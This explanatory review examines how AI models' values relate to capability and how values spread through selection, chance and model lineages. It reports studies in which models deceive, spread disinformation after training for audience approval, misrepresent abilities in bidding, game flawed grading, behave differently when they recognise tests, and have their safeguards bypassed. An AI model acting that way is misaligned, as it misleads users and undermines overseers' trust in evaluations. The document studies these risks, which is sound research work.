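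Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79%, and Sehwag and colleagues conclude that general capability is largely decoupled from the tendency to use harmful tools. They also found that OpenAI's o4-mini used harmful tools in 15.8% of scenarios when the tools' names sounded dangerous and in 59.3% when the names sounded harmless, although the tools and warnings were otherwise the same. A change this large could easily alter which models rank as the safest, so the relationship with capability may depend on the wording of the test.

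*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) also found no association, in a simulated market where 12 leading models ran businesses and exchanged emails. Models that earned more when working alone did not send misaligned emails at a higher or lower rate, and did not direct them disproportionately at weaker models. With only 12 models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.58 in either direction to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a fairly strong relationship.

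The same limitation affects a direct comparison of honesty with skill at deception. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared 12 models' MASK honesty scores with how often they won as the imposter in a game of deception. The correlation was −0.16, but even if the models were independent samples, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.67 to +0.45. GPT-5 was honest on MASK and about average as an imposter, which at least illustrates that a model can have the ability to deceive without being especially inclined to.

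Ability can also change how an existing value affects behaviour. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) measured how much less faithfully models carry out a task when they oppose the content. This gap grew from 7.2 percentage points in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to 26.1 in the 70-billion version, and from 11.3 to 24.7 between two sizes of OLMo 3. The paper attributes the growth partly to larger models holding stronger beliefs and having had more reinforcement for suppressing claims that conflict with them. But larger models are better at noticing such conflicts, so two models could object equally strongly to a claim while only the larger one notices the conflict and acts on it.

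Prompts also affect the traits a model shows. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), researchers instructed models to show different levels of traits such as introversion. For most combinations of model and trait, the correlation between the requested level and the level shown was at least 0.9. Copies of one model can therefore behave quite differently under different operators, so a comparison that gives each model one standard prompt may be a poor guide to the agents in use.

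The same paper found that adding measures of such tendencies to measures of capability slightly improved predictions of whether a model would succeed on unfamiliar benchmarks. This is weak evidence that tendencies can affect performance, but it doesn't show that they affect which models people choose.

### Successive models from one developer

Developers publish system cards, which describe how they tested a new model and often compare it with earlier ones. These comparisons hold the developer constant. But a developer may change a model's size, data and safety training all at once, in which case the comparison can't show which change affected its values.

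System cards can also include results that seem to be about values but don't measure them well. GPT-4's card reported that the model had pretended to be visually impaired so that a human worker would solve a CAPTCHA for it. This one case showed that GPT-4 could deceive someone, but not how often it would. The MASK paper objects that Anthropic in 2023 defined its honesty tests in terms of accurate and factual information, and more capable models will usually do better on such tests. *Safetywashing* criticises Google DeepMind for treating results on one version of the BBQ bias test as safety results, when scores on that version correlated with capability at 0.77.

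Outside evaluators can apply the same tests to several developers' models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers leading models released between 2022 and October 2025. According to a summary by the trade association techUK, *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute found that more capable models do not necessarily have better safeguards. It bypassed the safeguards of every system it tested, although some were much harder to break than others.

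A system's refusals can come from safeguards rather than the model's values, since a developer can put a filter around a model that would otherwise answer a dangerous question. The finding is therefore mainly evidence about how much effort developers put into protecting their models.

### Models that recognise a test

Comparisons of models' values usually assume that the models behave in tests as they do in ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it might be in a test. It also reports that, for each of six models, a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones using the model's internal activations, though this doesn't mean that the models acted on the difference.

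If more capable models recognise tests more often, a comparison can show an association between capability and good behaviour that doesn't exist in ordinary use. Suppose all models misbehave 20% of the time when they think they are in ordinary use, and never when they recognise a test. If the more capable models recognise 80% of tests and the less capable ones 20%, the more capable models will misbehave in 4% of tests and the less capable ones in 16%. The more capable models will look much safer, even though all the models behave alike in ordinary use.

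It is unclear how much models' recognition of evaluations rises with capability. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports a clear increase with size across 15 models from four families. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) found no such pattern within families. In two of them, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, the strength of the signal either fluctuated or fell as size increased. The studies used different models and methods, which may explain the disagreement. Both results could also be correct, because a trend across families can coexist with the opposite trend within each one.

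### Developers and related models

A trend across pooled models can reverse within each developer's models. Suppose one developer's three models score 40, 50 and 60 on capability and 50, 45 and 40 on caution, while another developer's models score 70, 80 and 90 on capability and 80, 75 and 70 on caution. The correlation across all six models is +0.72, but each developer's more capable models are less cautious.

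The pooled trend in this example comes from differences between the developers, which could arise if one company has more money to spend on both capability and safety. Such differences don't explain every pooled result, however. When Amin subtracted each family's average from the scores of larger models, the correlation between HellaSwag and TruthfulQA rose from 0.71 to 0.82.

Related models also make the evidence look more extensive than it is. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* found the same pattern in a third group, Tulu 3, where the gap was 23.2 points for the smaller model and 31.4 for the larger. But the three groups are not three independent confirmations, because the Allen Institute for AI made Tulu 3 from Llama 3.1 and also makes OLMo.

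The 27 models in the MASK comparison came from five families. If all 27 were independent, a correlation of −0.60 would have a 95% interval from about −0.80 to −0.28, which excludes zero. If similarities within families reduced the effective sample size to eight, the interval would run from about −0.92 to +0.18. The whole association could then be due to how capability and values happened to be paired in a few families.

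### Correcting for descent

Correcting for shared developers matters when predicting whether an association between capability and values would reappear in new models from other developers. The Price equation doesn't need this correction, because it uses the covariance between capability and values in the current population, whatever caused it. If capable models are less honest because two developers made them that way, competition on capability will still favour dishonesty in the next round.

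Takemoto partly corrected for relatedness among models by letting each model family have its own average and slope. Larger models were still closer to human preferences. But the analysis used only five groups, one of which combined all models outside the DeepSeek, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Linguists have a similar problem, because related languages share features through common ancestry. *Computational Typology* (2025) points out that giving each language family its own average ignores the structure inside the family. Among AI models, two recent fine-tunes of one base model may have far more in common than two models from different generations of the same family.

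Biologists and linguists deal with this by including the family tree in the regression. For AI models, the equation would be

v = α + β·c + e

where β is the change in a value that goes with one more unit of capability. An ordinary regression assumes that the errors, e, are unrelated between models. The corrected version sets the covariance of the errors for models i and j to σ²·Sij, where Sij is the share of their development history that the two have in common. It might be 0.8 for two fine-tunes of the same base model, 0.3 for two base models from one developer, and 0 for unrelated models. Researchers could also let the data determine how strongly a value follows ancestry, by multiplying all the shared portions by a number between 0 and 1.

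If the errors of any two models in a set of n have correlation ρ, the set provides as much information about average values as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent models. With ρ = 0.8, fifty fine-tunes of one base model provide as much information about this average as about 1.2 independent models. They can still show how values change with capability within that lineage. To separate a developer's influence from that of capability, researchers would need several models of different capability from each of many developers.

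Researchers would also need to know how the models are related, which developers don't always disclose. When this is unknown, they could use a family tree like the one *LLM DNA* (2025) inferred from differences in how models function. That tree generally recovered the known order of development, including the step from Llama 2 to Llama 3, without using release dates. However, two models might look related only because they hold the same values, so correcting for a tree based on behaviour could remove part of the effect being measured. Researchers could reduce this problem by building the tree from answers unrelated to the value they are studying. A tree also can't represent a model that learned from another family's outputs or was merged from several parents, but the regression can still include such models because it needs only the shared history of each pair.

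## Experiments that change values or select for success

Comparisons of finished models can't separate the effect of a model's values from the effects of everything else its developer did differently, but experimenters can change one thing at a time. They can train new values into a model and measure its capability, or train a model to win and then check its conduct. They can also copy the most successful agents over many generations, which comes closest to the process the Price equation describes.

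### Training different values into one model

If certain values always made a model less capable, capability and values would be linked whatever developers chose to do. In most experiments so far, the loss of capability has been small.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes training gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to follow a written constitution containing some arbitrary preferences. The trained models almost always picked the cheeses on a list and preferred American companies, which the original model rarely did. Their scores on graduate-level science questions and on following instructions stayed about the same. They exploited flawed grading less often in one test, where they might be told that a thank-you note would earn points for phrases like "grateful". They cheated about as often as before in a test of software repair.

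Training a model to have malicious values can also have little effect on its capability. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training malicious characters into Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B barely changed their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

*Open Character Training* (2025) reports one exception. Of three personas trained into three models, only the deliberately misaligned one noticeably lowered benchmark scores, mostly on tests of factual recall. The paper attributes such losses to traits that refer directly to intelligence or to following instructions. A model trained to give bad answers will score badly even if it knows as much as before, so this result is weak evidence that malice reduces ability.

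Adding values earlier in training seems to reduce capability slightly more. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested models whose initial training data contained extra text about well-behaved AI. Their average score across seven benchmarks fell by 2 to 4 percentage points, to between 45% and 48%. This is a loss of roughly 4% to 8% of the original score, though the paper doesn't consider it notable.

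*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) reports the largest loss of capability. It used an adjustable setting to push models towards helpful, honest and harmless answers. Raising the setting from 0 to 2 lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's score on school mathematics problems from 82.2% to 65.5%. The same change lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score only from 57.0% to 54.7%, and barely changed its MMLU score. The amount of capability lost by instilling a value may therefore depend heavily on the model and the task, and an average over several benchmarks can hide a serious loss on one.

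These drops in score can be converted into correlations. Suppose half of all models receive value training that lowers their scores by 3 points, and scores otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 15. The correlation between having the value and being capable will be about −0.1. If the training lowers scores by 16.7 points, as it did for Qwen in mathematics, the correlation will be about −0.49.

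That calculation assumes that developers who use the training are otherwise as good as the rest at building capable agents. If the richest developers do the most value training, the correlation could easily be positive. A small loss of capability from the training shows that designers can separate a value from capability, but the two may still be correlated across the agents they build. Similarly, painting a car red doesn't make it slower, but red may still be more common among fast cars because of who buys them.

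A benchmark also can't measure whether customers would choose the trained version, so training that doesn't reduce capability could still have a large direct effect on success.

### Training one model to win

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training for competitive success would change a model's conduct. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on three tasks: writing sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social-media posts about news stories. Each task had 1,024 items for training and 1,024 others for testing. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 personas. Each persona read two competing messages, explained its reaction and chose one.

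El and Zou used two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, a model wrote two messages about the same item and trained on the one that most personas preferred, along with the reasoning that produced it. Text feedback did the same and also trained the model to predict what the personas thought. They then used GPT-4o to check messages from the trained and untrained models for several kinds of misconduct. The table gives the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean that the audience liked the trained and untrained versions equally.

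| Task | Conduct measured | Qwen: win rate | Qwen: share before and after | Llama: win rate | Llama: share before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Misrepresentation | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections | Disinformation | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Elections | Populism | 53.0% | 26.69% → 29.87% | 54.9% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Social media | Disinformation | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |
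| Social media | Encouraging harmful behaviour | 57.5% | 1.60% → 1.86% | 52.4% | 0.98% → 1.37% |

Misconduct rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

The relative increases sound more dramatic than the absolute ones. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, means that Qwen's social-media posts containing disinformation rose from about 17 in 1,024 to 49. That rise is too large to attribute to chance, but Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose only from about 9 to 13, which could easily be chance. The paper's standard deviations don't show whether a rise is due to chance, because they come from running GPT-4o's check three times and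 so measure the check's consistency.

The paper's summary also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. The sales figure is the amount by which Llama's win rate exceeded 50% after rejection fine-tuning, and the deception figure is the relative rise in misrepresentation after text feedback.

Success and misconduct didn't always go together. Qwen's sales pitches became slightly more misleading but hardly more successful, while Llama won more often on social media and spread less disinformation. El and Zou also compared the trained models only with untrained ones. Comparing them with models trained on randomly chosen messages would show how much of the change came from the extra training itself.

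The closest thing to a replication so far appears to be El and Zou's own repeat of the experiment, which defined personas by demographic details instead of biographies. The gains in success persisted, and populism rose by an average of 19.3% and misrepresentation by 18.0% in relative terms. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell by 5.7%. The tendency to exaggerate therefore looks fairly robust, but the tendency to spread disinformation depends on the audience.

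Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons. However, they were only comparing descriptions, and never received a product that didn't match its description. El and Zou acknowledge that buyers who can return goods and leave reviews might punish invented claims.

The sycophancy experiment by Soubki and colleagues, in which models learned to follow hints that were often right, shows more clearly why unrewarded conduct can change during training. Models learned to follow hints only when doing so helped them get the right answer. The researchers also trained models with hints that were right 25% of the time, no better than guessing among four options, or only 10% of the time. By the end of training, those models' answers hardly depended on the hint.

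Competition can change how agents behave even when their weights stay fixed. *Evolving Deception* (2026) used 50 bidding scenarios in which two agents competed for a client's contract, each with private information about its own abilities. According to a summary by Pilgrim and colleagues, agents that rewrote their own instructions came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so.

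A description of the stakes can be enough to change how agents behave. *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) had ten models choose memes to post in a simulated market. When told that an agent's survival depended on its earnings, every model chose harmful memes more often, by 14.8 percentage points on average. The models did this from the first round, before they could have learned from losses.

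In all these cases, competition changes an agent from within, which counts as transmission rather than selection in a population of whole models. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, classing training within a single run as "developmental optimisation" and using "selection" only for the copying, modification and abandonment of finished models.

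The difference matters for forecasts. If every model on the market were equally honest, customers could not make the population less honest by choosing among them, but a developer could by training those models on customers' approval. If some models are more dishonest than others and dishonesty attracts customers, a dishonest model can take over the market without any retraining.

### Copying the most successful agents

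Sakib and colleagues also ran a tournament among their ten models, without copying the winners. The three models that chose the fewest harmful memes took the top three places, and the two that chose the most took the bottom two. They report a correlation of +0.55 between avoiding harm and success, though calculating it directly from the final standings gives about +0.88.

The result doesn't show that being harmless generally raises earnings. Moderators removed 30% of harmful posts, which made harmful memes a losing choice on average, and the two worst models were fairly small and may have played badly in other ways. A better comparison replaces the result of each harmful choice with the agent's average result from harmless jokes. Nine of the ten agents would have earned more, so avoiding harm probably increased earnings directly in this market, though it might have reduced them if moderators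 had removed fewer posts.

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, added copying over generations. Twelve agents played a game in which one agent could give up some of its resources and another would receive twice as much. After 12 rounds, the six richest survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Each run lasted ten generations and used a single model, with five runs each for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o.

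Outcomes varied widely, both between models and between runs with the same model. Average resources fell in all five GPT-4o runs, and several Gemini runs improved before cooperation collapsed. Cooperation grew in three of the five Claude runs. In those three, agents gave away 50%, 53% and 54% of their resources in the first generation, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspected that cooperation can't take hold if it starts below some threshold. Five runs can only suggest this, but if it is right, small chance differences in the first generation could decide which values a population ends up with.

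It is unclear how much of this was due to selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. The populations might therefore have diverged just because new agents rewrote the strategies they read, and Vallinder and Hughes could not rule this out. Agents were also told that the best half would survive, so they could adapt deliberately. A strategy involves skill as well as generosity, so its success is not a simple measure of whether generosity helps. For example, one Claude strategy from the tenth generation used weighted averages of earlier donations and penalized stingy partners.

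Pilgrim and colleagues avoided two of these problems by hiding the payment rules in their markets and including a version without selection, but the traits that evolved were not values. In the market that charged for tokens, inherited prompts came to include phrases such as "You are a silent calculator", which is an instruction about method and has little to do with values.

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let both values and models vary. They simulated 512 users, who each chose one of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and told it to be either collective or selfish. The models wrote strategies in advance as computer programs, which played games about contributing to a public good, preventing a disaster and harvesting a shared resource.

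After each generation, every user compared results with another user chosen at random and copied that user's model and attitude with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^−(π′ − π))

where π is the user's own payoff and π′ is the other's, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Users with equal payoffs copy each other half the time, and a user whose peer did better by 0.1 copies with a probability of about 52.5%. This is a weak preference, but it can add up over 2,000 generations. Users who switched received a new program written by the same model with the same attitude, so they inherited a kind of agent and not an exact strategy. Occasional random changes kept all six combinations in play.

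If attitude made no difference to success, about half the users should end up with collective agents on average. The actual share, averaged over 100 runs, depended on how many agents played together.

| Game | Collective agents, groups of 4 | Collective agents, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public good | 40% | 11% |
| Preventing a disaster | 18% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% |

In a small group, chance sometimes brings several cooperative agents together, and they do very well. If half the population is cooperative, an average of one in 16 groups of four will be entirely cooperative. A group of 64 will almost always include selfish agents, who can exploit the cooperative ones.

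The effect of attitude even changed direction within one model. In the shared-resource game with groups of four, collective GPT agents made up 6% of the population and selfish ones 2%. With groups of 64, collective agents still made up 6%, but selfish ones made up 29%. Because the model was the same, the reversal is good evidence that d, the direct effect of a value on success, can depend on group size.

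*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) found a similar dependence in a game where players must jointly reach a target to avoid a loss. It calculated which existing models payoff-based selection would favour. When the whole population played at one table, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, the model that contributed least, and tables then reached the target less often. In populations of more than about seven or eight agents, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite instead, unless the risk of loss was low. Removing one of the candidate models could also change the winner, so the result is specific to the set of models compared.

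Capability was not fully under control in any of the experiments that copied agents.

| Experiment | What successors inherit | Size | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vallinder and Hughes | A strategy, which they then rewrite | 12 agents, 10 generations, 5 runs per model | Same model within a run, but strategies differ in skill |
| Pilgrim and colleagues | A system prompt, slightly rewritten | 20 agents, 25 rounds, 10 runs per condition | Same model, but prompts strongly affect accuracy |
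| Willis and colleagues | A model and an attitude | 512 users, 2,000 generations, 100 runs per game and group size | Three models compete, with no separate measure of capability |

The effect of a value may depend on the agent's level of skill, so even holding capability constant would not give a single answer. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) compared aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies in repeated games. In that setting, extra skill made aggression more competitive. When researchers asked models to criticise and improve their own strategies, the aggressive ones performed better, while the cooperative and neutral ones hardly changed.

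### Varying values and capability together

A direct test would pair each of several sets of values with each of several levels of capability. Researchers could take one family of models at three sizes, train three characters into each, and start with equal numbers of all nine combinations. Agents would compete at ordinary tasks such as repairing software, and those that completed more would be copied more often. The researchers would not reward or punish conduct directly. Exact copying would keep the transmission term at zero.

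The characters might include one that refuses to exploit flawed tests, one that is willing to, and one with an arbitrary preference, such as for certain cheeses. The arbitrary preference should have no effect, so if it spread, the cause would have to be chance or an accidental link with capability.

Researchers would need to measure capability before the competition, on separate tasks that nobody can game. If they defined capability as success in the competition, equally capable agents would be equally successful by definition, so d would be zero. They would also have to measure capability again after training the characters, since training in the same value can reduce capability more in one model than in another.

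In a simplified version, agents have one of two levels of capability and one of two characters. Suppose only the highly capable agents can find flaws in the tests, so only they gain from being willing to cheat.

| Capability | Successors if the agent refuses to cheat | Successors if it is willing to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| High | 1.6 | 2.0 |

With equal numbers in each group, b is 0.8 and d is −0.2. The share that refuses to cheat falls from 50% to 46.4% in one round. This is entirely a direct effect, because capability and values were independent at the start.

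Researchers could then start another population in which 30% of the highly capable agents refuse to cheat, compared with 70% of the others. The overall share of agents that refuse would fall from 50% to 41.0%, with about 5.6 points of the drop being indirect and 3.5 direct. Comparing the two populations would show how much of the change came from the initial link with capability.

In this example, refusing to cheat doesn't change the average number of successors for less capable agents, but lowers it by 0.4 for highly capable ones. Averaging d across all agents hides this difference, so researchers should estimate d separately at each capability level. The difference also makes capability and values statistically dependent. After one round in the balanced population, 44% of the highly capable agents refuse to cheat, compared with 50% of the others.

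Detecting small effects would require a large experiment. Suppose agents with one character complete 50% of their tasks and equally capable agents with another complete 49%. Researchers would need about 39,000 independent tasks for each character to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. An effect of that size may still matter over many generations. If agents with a particular value leave 2% fewer successors each generation than agents without it, their share of the population will fall from 50% to about 12% after 100 generations.

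Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies agents' capability and values independently. Willis and colleagues came closest by crossing three models with two attitudes, but they didn't choose the models to represent levels of capability. Cooperating in their games also meant giving up some payoff, so attitude affected payoffs by design. Pilgrim and colleagues had better controls but didn't vary their agents' values.

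## Founders, chance and designers in model lineages

If a value neither affects success nor is correlated with capability, competition doesn't change its expected share of the population. Its actual share can still change a lot by chance, especially when there are only a few lineages. Its initial share depends on a few early models, and developers can change a lineage's values at any later point.

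### Chance among a few lineages

Suppose ten developers each run one lineage, all of the same size. In every generation, each developer picks one of the ten lineages at random and builds its next model from that one, so the new model inherits that lineage's values. Biologists call this the Wright–Fisher model. Several developers may pick the same lineage, and a lineage that nobody picks dies out, so eventually all ten models descend from a single ancestor.

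Suppose three of the ten lineages are frank with users and the other seven flatter them. The developers' choices don't depend on this difference, so the share of frank lineages in each generation would average 30% across many runs. But once all the lineages descend from a single ancestor, the share in any one run is either 0% or 100%. The average can stay at 30% only if frankness takes over in 30% of the runs. A neutral value's chance of taking over therefore equals its starting share.

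Luck also removes diversity, which we can measure as the chance that two random picks from the population hold different values. With N lineages, diversity falls by an average of 1/N per generation. Two random picks from the new generation have a 1/N chance of landing on the same lineage, in which case they can't differ. Otherwise they land on two lineages whose parents were independent random picks from the previous generation, so they differ as often as picks from that generation did. After t generations, the fraction of diversity that remains is, on average,

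(1 − 1/N)^t

Ten lineages keep about 35% of their diversity after ten generations, while a thousand keep 99%. If half the lineages start with a value, the value takes very roughly 1.4N generations to spread to all of them or disappear, where N is the number of lineages. That is about 7 generations for five lineages and 1,400 for a thousand.

Real developers mostly build on their own earlier AI systems instead of a random rival's, so lineages probably die out more slowly than the model predicts. It also ignores new values, which training can introduce at any time. The model is more useful for showing why the number of lineages matters than for predicting when one will take over.

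### Unequal lineages and identical copies

Real lineages also differ in size. The effective number of lineages is the number of equally large lineages that would show as much drift as the real, unequal ones. If pᵢ is the share of the population that belongs to lineage i, the effective number is

1/Σpᵢ²

If four lineages have shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the agents, the squares of the shares add up to 0.30, so the effective number of lineages is 1/0.30, or about 3.3. The sum of squares is the chance that two randomly chosen agents belong to the same lineage. Economists use the same sum to measure how concentrated a market is.

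Small lineages add very little to the effective number. If one lineage has 90% of the population and a hundred others share the rest equally, the effective number for all 101 lineages is only 1.2. For predicting drift, the shares should also describe what each lineage contributes to the next generation, so a model with 40% of today's users but no successors contributes nothing.

All copies of one model count as a single lineage, however many there are. A million running copies start with the same values, and a lawsuit or a price rise affects them all at once. Fine-tunes of one base model are partly separate, depending on how much further training has changed the value in question.

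When there are few founding lineages, chance also strongly affects which values a population starts with. Suppose one in five developers would build agents that accept correction. Among five founding lineages, there is a 33% chance that none accepts correction and a 6% chance that most do. Among a hundred, the share that accept correction would usually be between 12% and 28%. The influence of a few ancestors on a population is called a founder effect, and it lasts as long as descendants keep their ancestors' values.

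### When luck outweighs selection

Luck also affects the spread of values that do influence success. Suppose half the lineages hold a value that leaves them with 2% fewer successors than the rest. Selection then lowers the value's share by about 0.5 percentage points in the first generation. Among five lineages, luck typically moves the share up or down by about 22 points, so the effect of selection is almost undetectable. Among 5,000 lineages, luck moves it by only about 0.7 points, and these random movements tend to cancel out over time while selection keeps lowering the share.

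The geneticist Motoo Kimura derived a formula for the chance that a value takes over under both influences. If half of N lineages start with a value that reduces their number of successors by a small fraction s, the chance is approximately

1/(1 + e^(Ns))

| Equally large lineages | Chance of taking over with 2% fewer successors | Chance of taking over with 0.2% fewer successors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 47.5% | 49.8% |
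| 50 | 27% | 47.5% |
| 500 | 0.005% | 27% |
| 5,000 | Practically zero | 0.005% |

Chance outweighs a fitness difference well below 1/N, where N is the effective number of lineages. The same value can therefore be neutral in practice among five lineages and strongly selected among thousands. In an earlier example, which assumed a very large population, a 2% disadvantage reduced a value's share from 50% to about 12% over 100 generations. Among five lineages, the value would probably have taken over or disappeared long before then, with nearly equal chances of each.

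Selection can also be strong at one level and weak at another. Thousands of businesses may write their own system prompts for the same model and copy the prompts that earn the most. If how honest a prompt makes an agent changes its success by 2%, that difference could strongly affect which prompts spread, even if it was too small to affect which of five base models survived.

### What the Hugging Face family trees record

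Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 links between a parent model and a fine-tune on Hugging Face, and about 119.8 million pairs of fine-tunes with the same parent. Two fine-tunes picked at random therefore have about a 1 in 152 chance of sharing a parent. The chance would be about the same if the fine-tunes were divided equally among 150 parents, so the effective number for these open models is about 150.

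The effective number of base models behind these fine-tunes can only be lower, because different parents may share a base. The records also treat different sizes of the same model, such as two versions of Qwen 1.5, as unrelated families, although one company built them and probably trained them in similar ways. The count includes image and speech models, leaves out closed models, and measures uploads rather than use. Only a few companies make the leading closed models, so the effective number among the agents most people use may well be below ten. Shared training data would lower it further, and may be one reason large models from different developers have similar preferences.

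Most recorded lineages are short. Only 40,922 of the fine-tunes, about 21%, have a recorded grandparent, though a few family trees are nearly 40 generations deep. Most founders' traits have therefore had only one generation to change.

Some traits still change quickly. Licences differed between parent and child in 15% of 320,065 recorded pairs, and tasks differed in 23%. If values changed as often as licences, and each change were independent, about half of all lineages would still have their founder's value after four generations, and the founder effect would be fairly weak after that.

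Purely random changes would go in both directions about equally often. Laufer and colleagues found that they could order the 20 most common licences so that 84% of all changes between them went in the same direction. For tasks, the figure was 95%. They call these one-way changes "drifts", but drift in the biological sense has no direction. In the Price equation, such changes belong to the transmission term.

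Licences tended to become less restrictive. Google's licence for its Gemma family of open models requires anyone who distributes a modified version to pass on the same agreement. Yet when developers of Gemma fine-tunes changed the licence, they most often switched to one of two standard licences with no such requirement. A developer's written rules for its model's descendants may therefore have little effect once other people can modify the model.

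A parent's model card, the page that describes a model and its risks, was also about twice as long as its child's on average. If the card is the main record of what a base model's developer wanted the model to refuse, that information may be lost even when the model's descendants still refuse the same things.

Laufer and colleagues suggest that market demand and developers' habits explain these trends, but the records can't separate their effects. The records also don't cover values, so experiments on how models learn from one another provide more direct evidence about them.

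### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can pick up a trait from a teacher model's output even when the output has nothing to do with the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers tell the teacher that it loves cats and ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything other than correctly formatted numbers and train the student on the rest. The student then names cats more often, when asked for its favourite animal, than it did before this training.

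Cloud and colleagues found this only when the teacher and student shared a base model or were very similar in behaviour. They also proved that if both models start from the same weights, a small enough step of training on any of the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher, which helps to explain the finding. The numbers carry information about how the teacher's weights differ from the student's, even though they mean nothing to a human reader.

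A shared base may not be strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many teacher-student pairs of small language models from the Pythia family. For each type of pair, they compared the students with control students whose teacher had no preference for the target animal. The table gives the share of runs in which the student was more likely than any control to name the target animal, and the median increase in those runs.

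| What the teacher and student share | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Preferences even passed between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures, but the effect exceeded every control in only 14% of runs. This kind of inheritance is therefore much stronger within a lineage than between lineages, at least for Pythia. The contrast was smaller among OLMo models, where the median increase was 9.6 points for the same model and 2.1 to 3.4 points for the others.

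How much of a trait a teacher model passes on also depends on more than the trait's strength in the teacher. Tang and colleagues trained some teachers on documents that stated a preference at the beginning and others on documents that stated it at the end. The two groups were about equally biased, but the first group passed on much less of the preference. Testing a model's values may therefore not be enough to predict what its students will learn.

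The most useful follow-up for studying lineages is *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* by Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026). They gave copies of Qwen2.5-7B a preference for owls and repeated the number procedure for ten generations in three separate lineages. Each generation was a fresh copy of the base model trained only on its predecessor's numbers. The original teachers mentioned owls in every answer about animals. The share fell to 55.6% after one generation and 21.1% after ten. The base model mentioned owls in none of its 300 answers.

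Most of the loss came in the first step. If every generation had kept only 55.6% of its predecessor's rate, fewer than 1% of answers would have mentioned owls by the tenth. Ten generations are too few to tell whether the preference would eventually disappear or settle at some low level.

Chance also affected whether a lineage inherited the preference at all. Vo and colleagues trained eight teachers in the same way, apart from random choices such as which examples each one saw. All eight mentioned owls every time, but the share of their number sequences that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. In one lineage, the teacher so often wrote text instead of numbers that hardly any data passed the filter, and the preference died out. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three successful lineages because their teachers' sequences passed so often, so the rates above may be higher than a typical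 teacher would produce.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect can also depend on the prompt. One student, trained under Qwen's standard system prompt by a teacher that preferred wolves, mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with that prompt but only 12.9% with no system prompt, not far above the original model's 8.9%. Vo and colleagues found that their tenth-generation students never mentioned owls without the standard prompt, but the students' internal activations were still shifted towards those of the owl-preferring teachers. Adding a student's shift to the activations of the untreated base model made the base model mention owls in 18.9% of answers, even without the prompt. Tests could therefore miss an inherited trait if their conditions differed from those of the model's training.

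Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is a by-product of LoRA, which trains a small adapter instead of the whole model. In their experiments, it was strongest with adapters of moderate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues got preferences to pass between Pythia models while training all the weights, so adapters can't be the whole explanation. However, their models had only 160 million parameters, and the result may not hold for much larger ones.

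It is also unclear what the student inherits. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that a student that names owls more often may have learned the teacher's preference for owls, or only the concept the teacher kept favouring. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher with one trait can make related traits more likely in its student, so inheritance may be less exact than copying. A preference for one animal is also a poor proxy for a value such as honesty.

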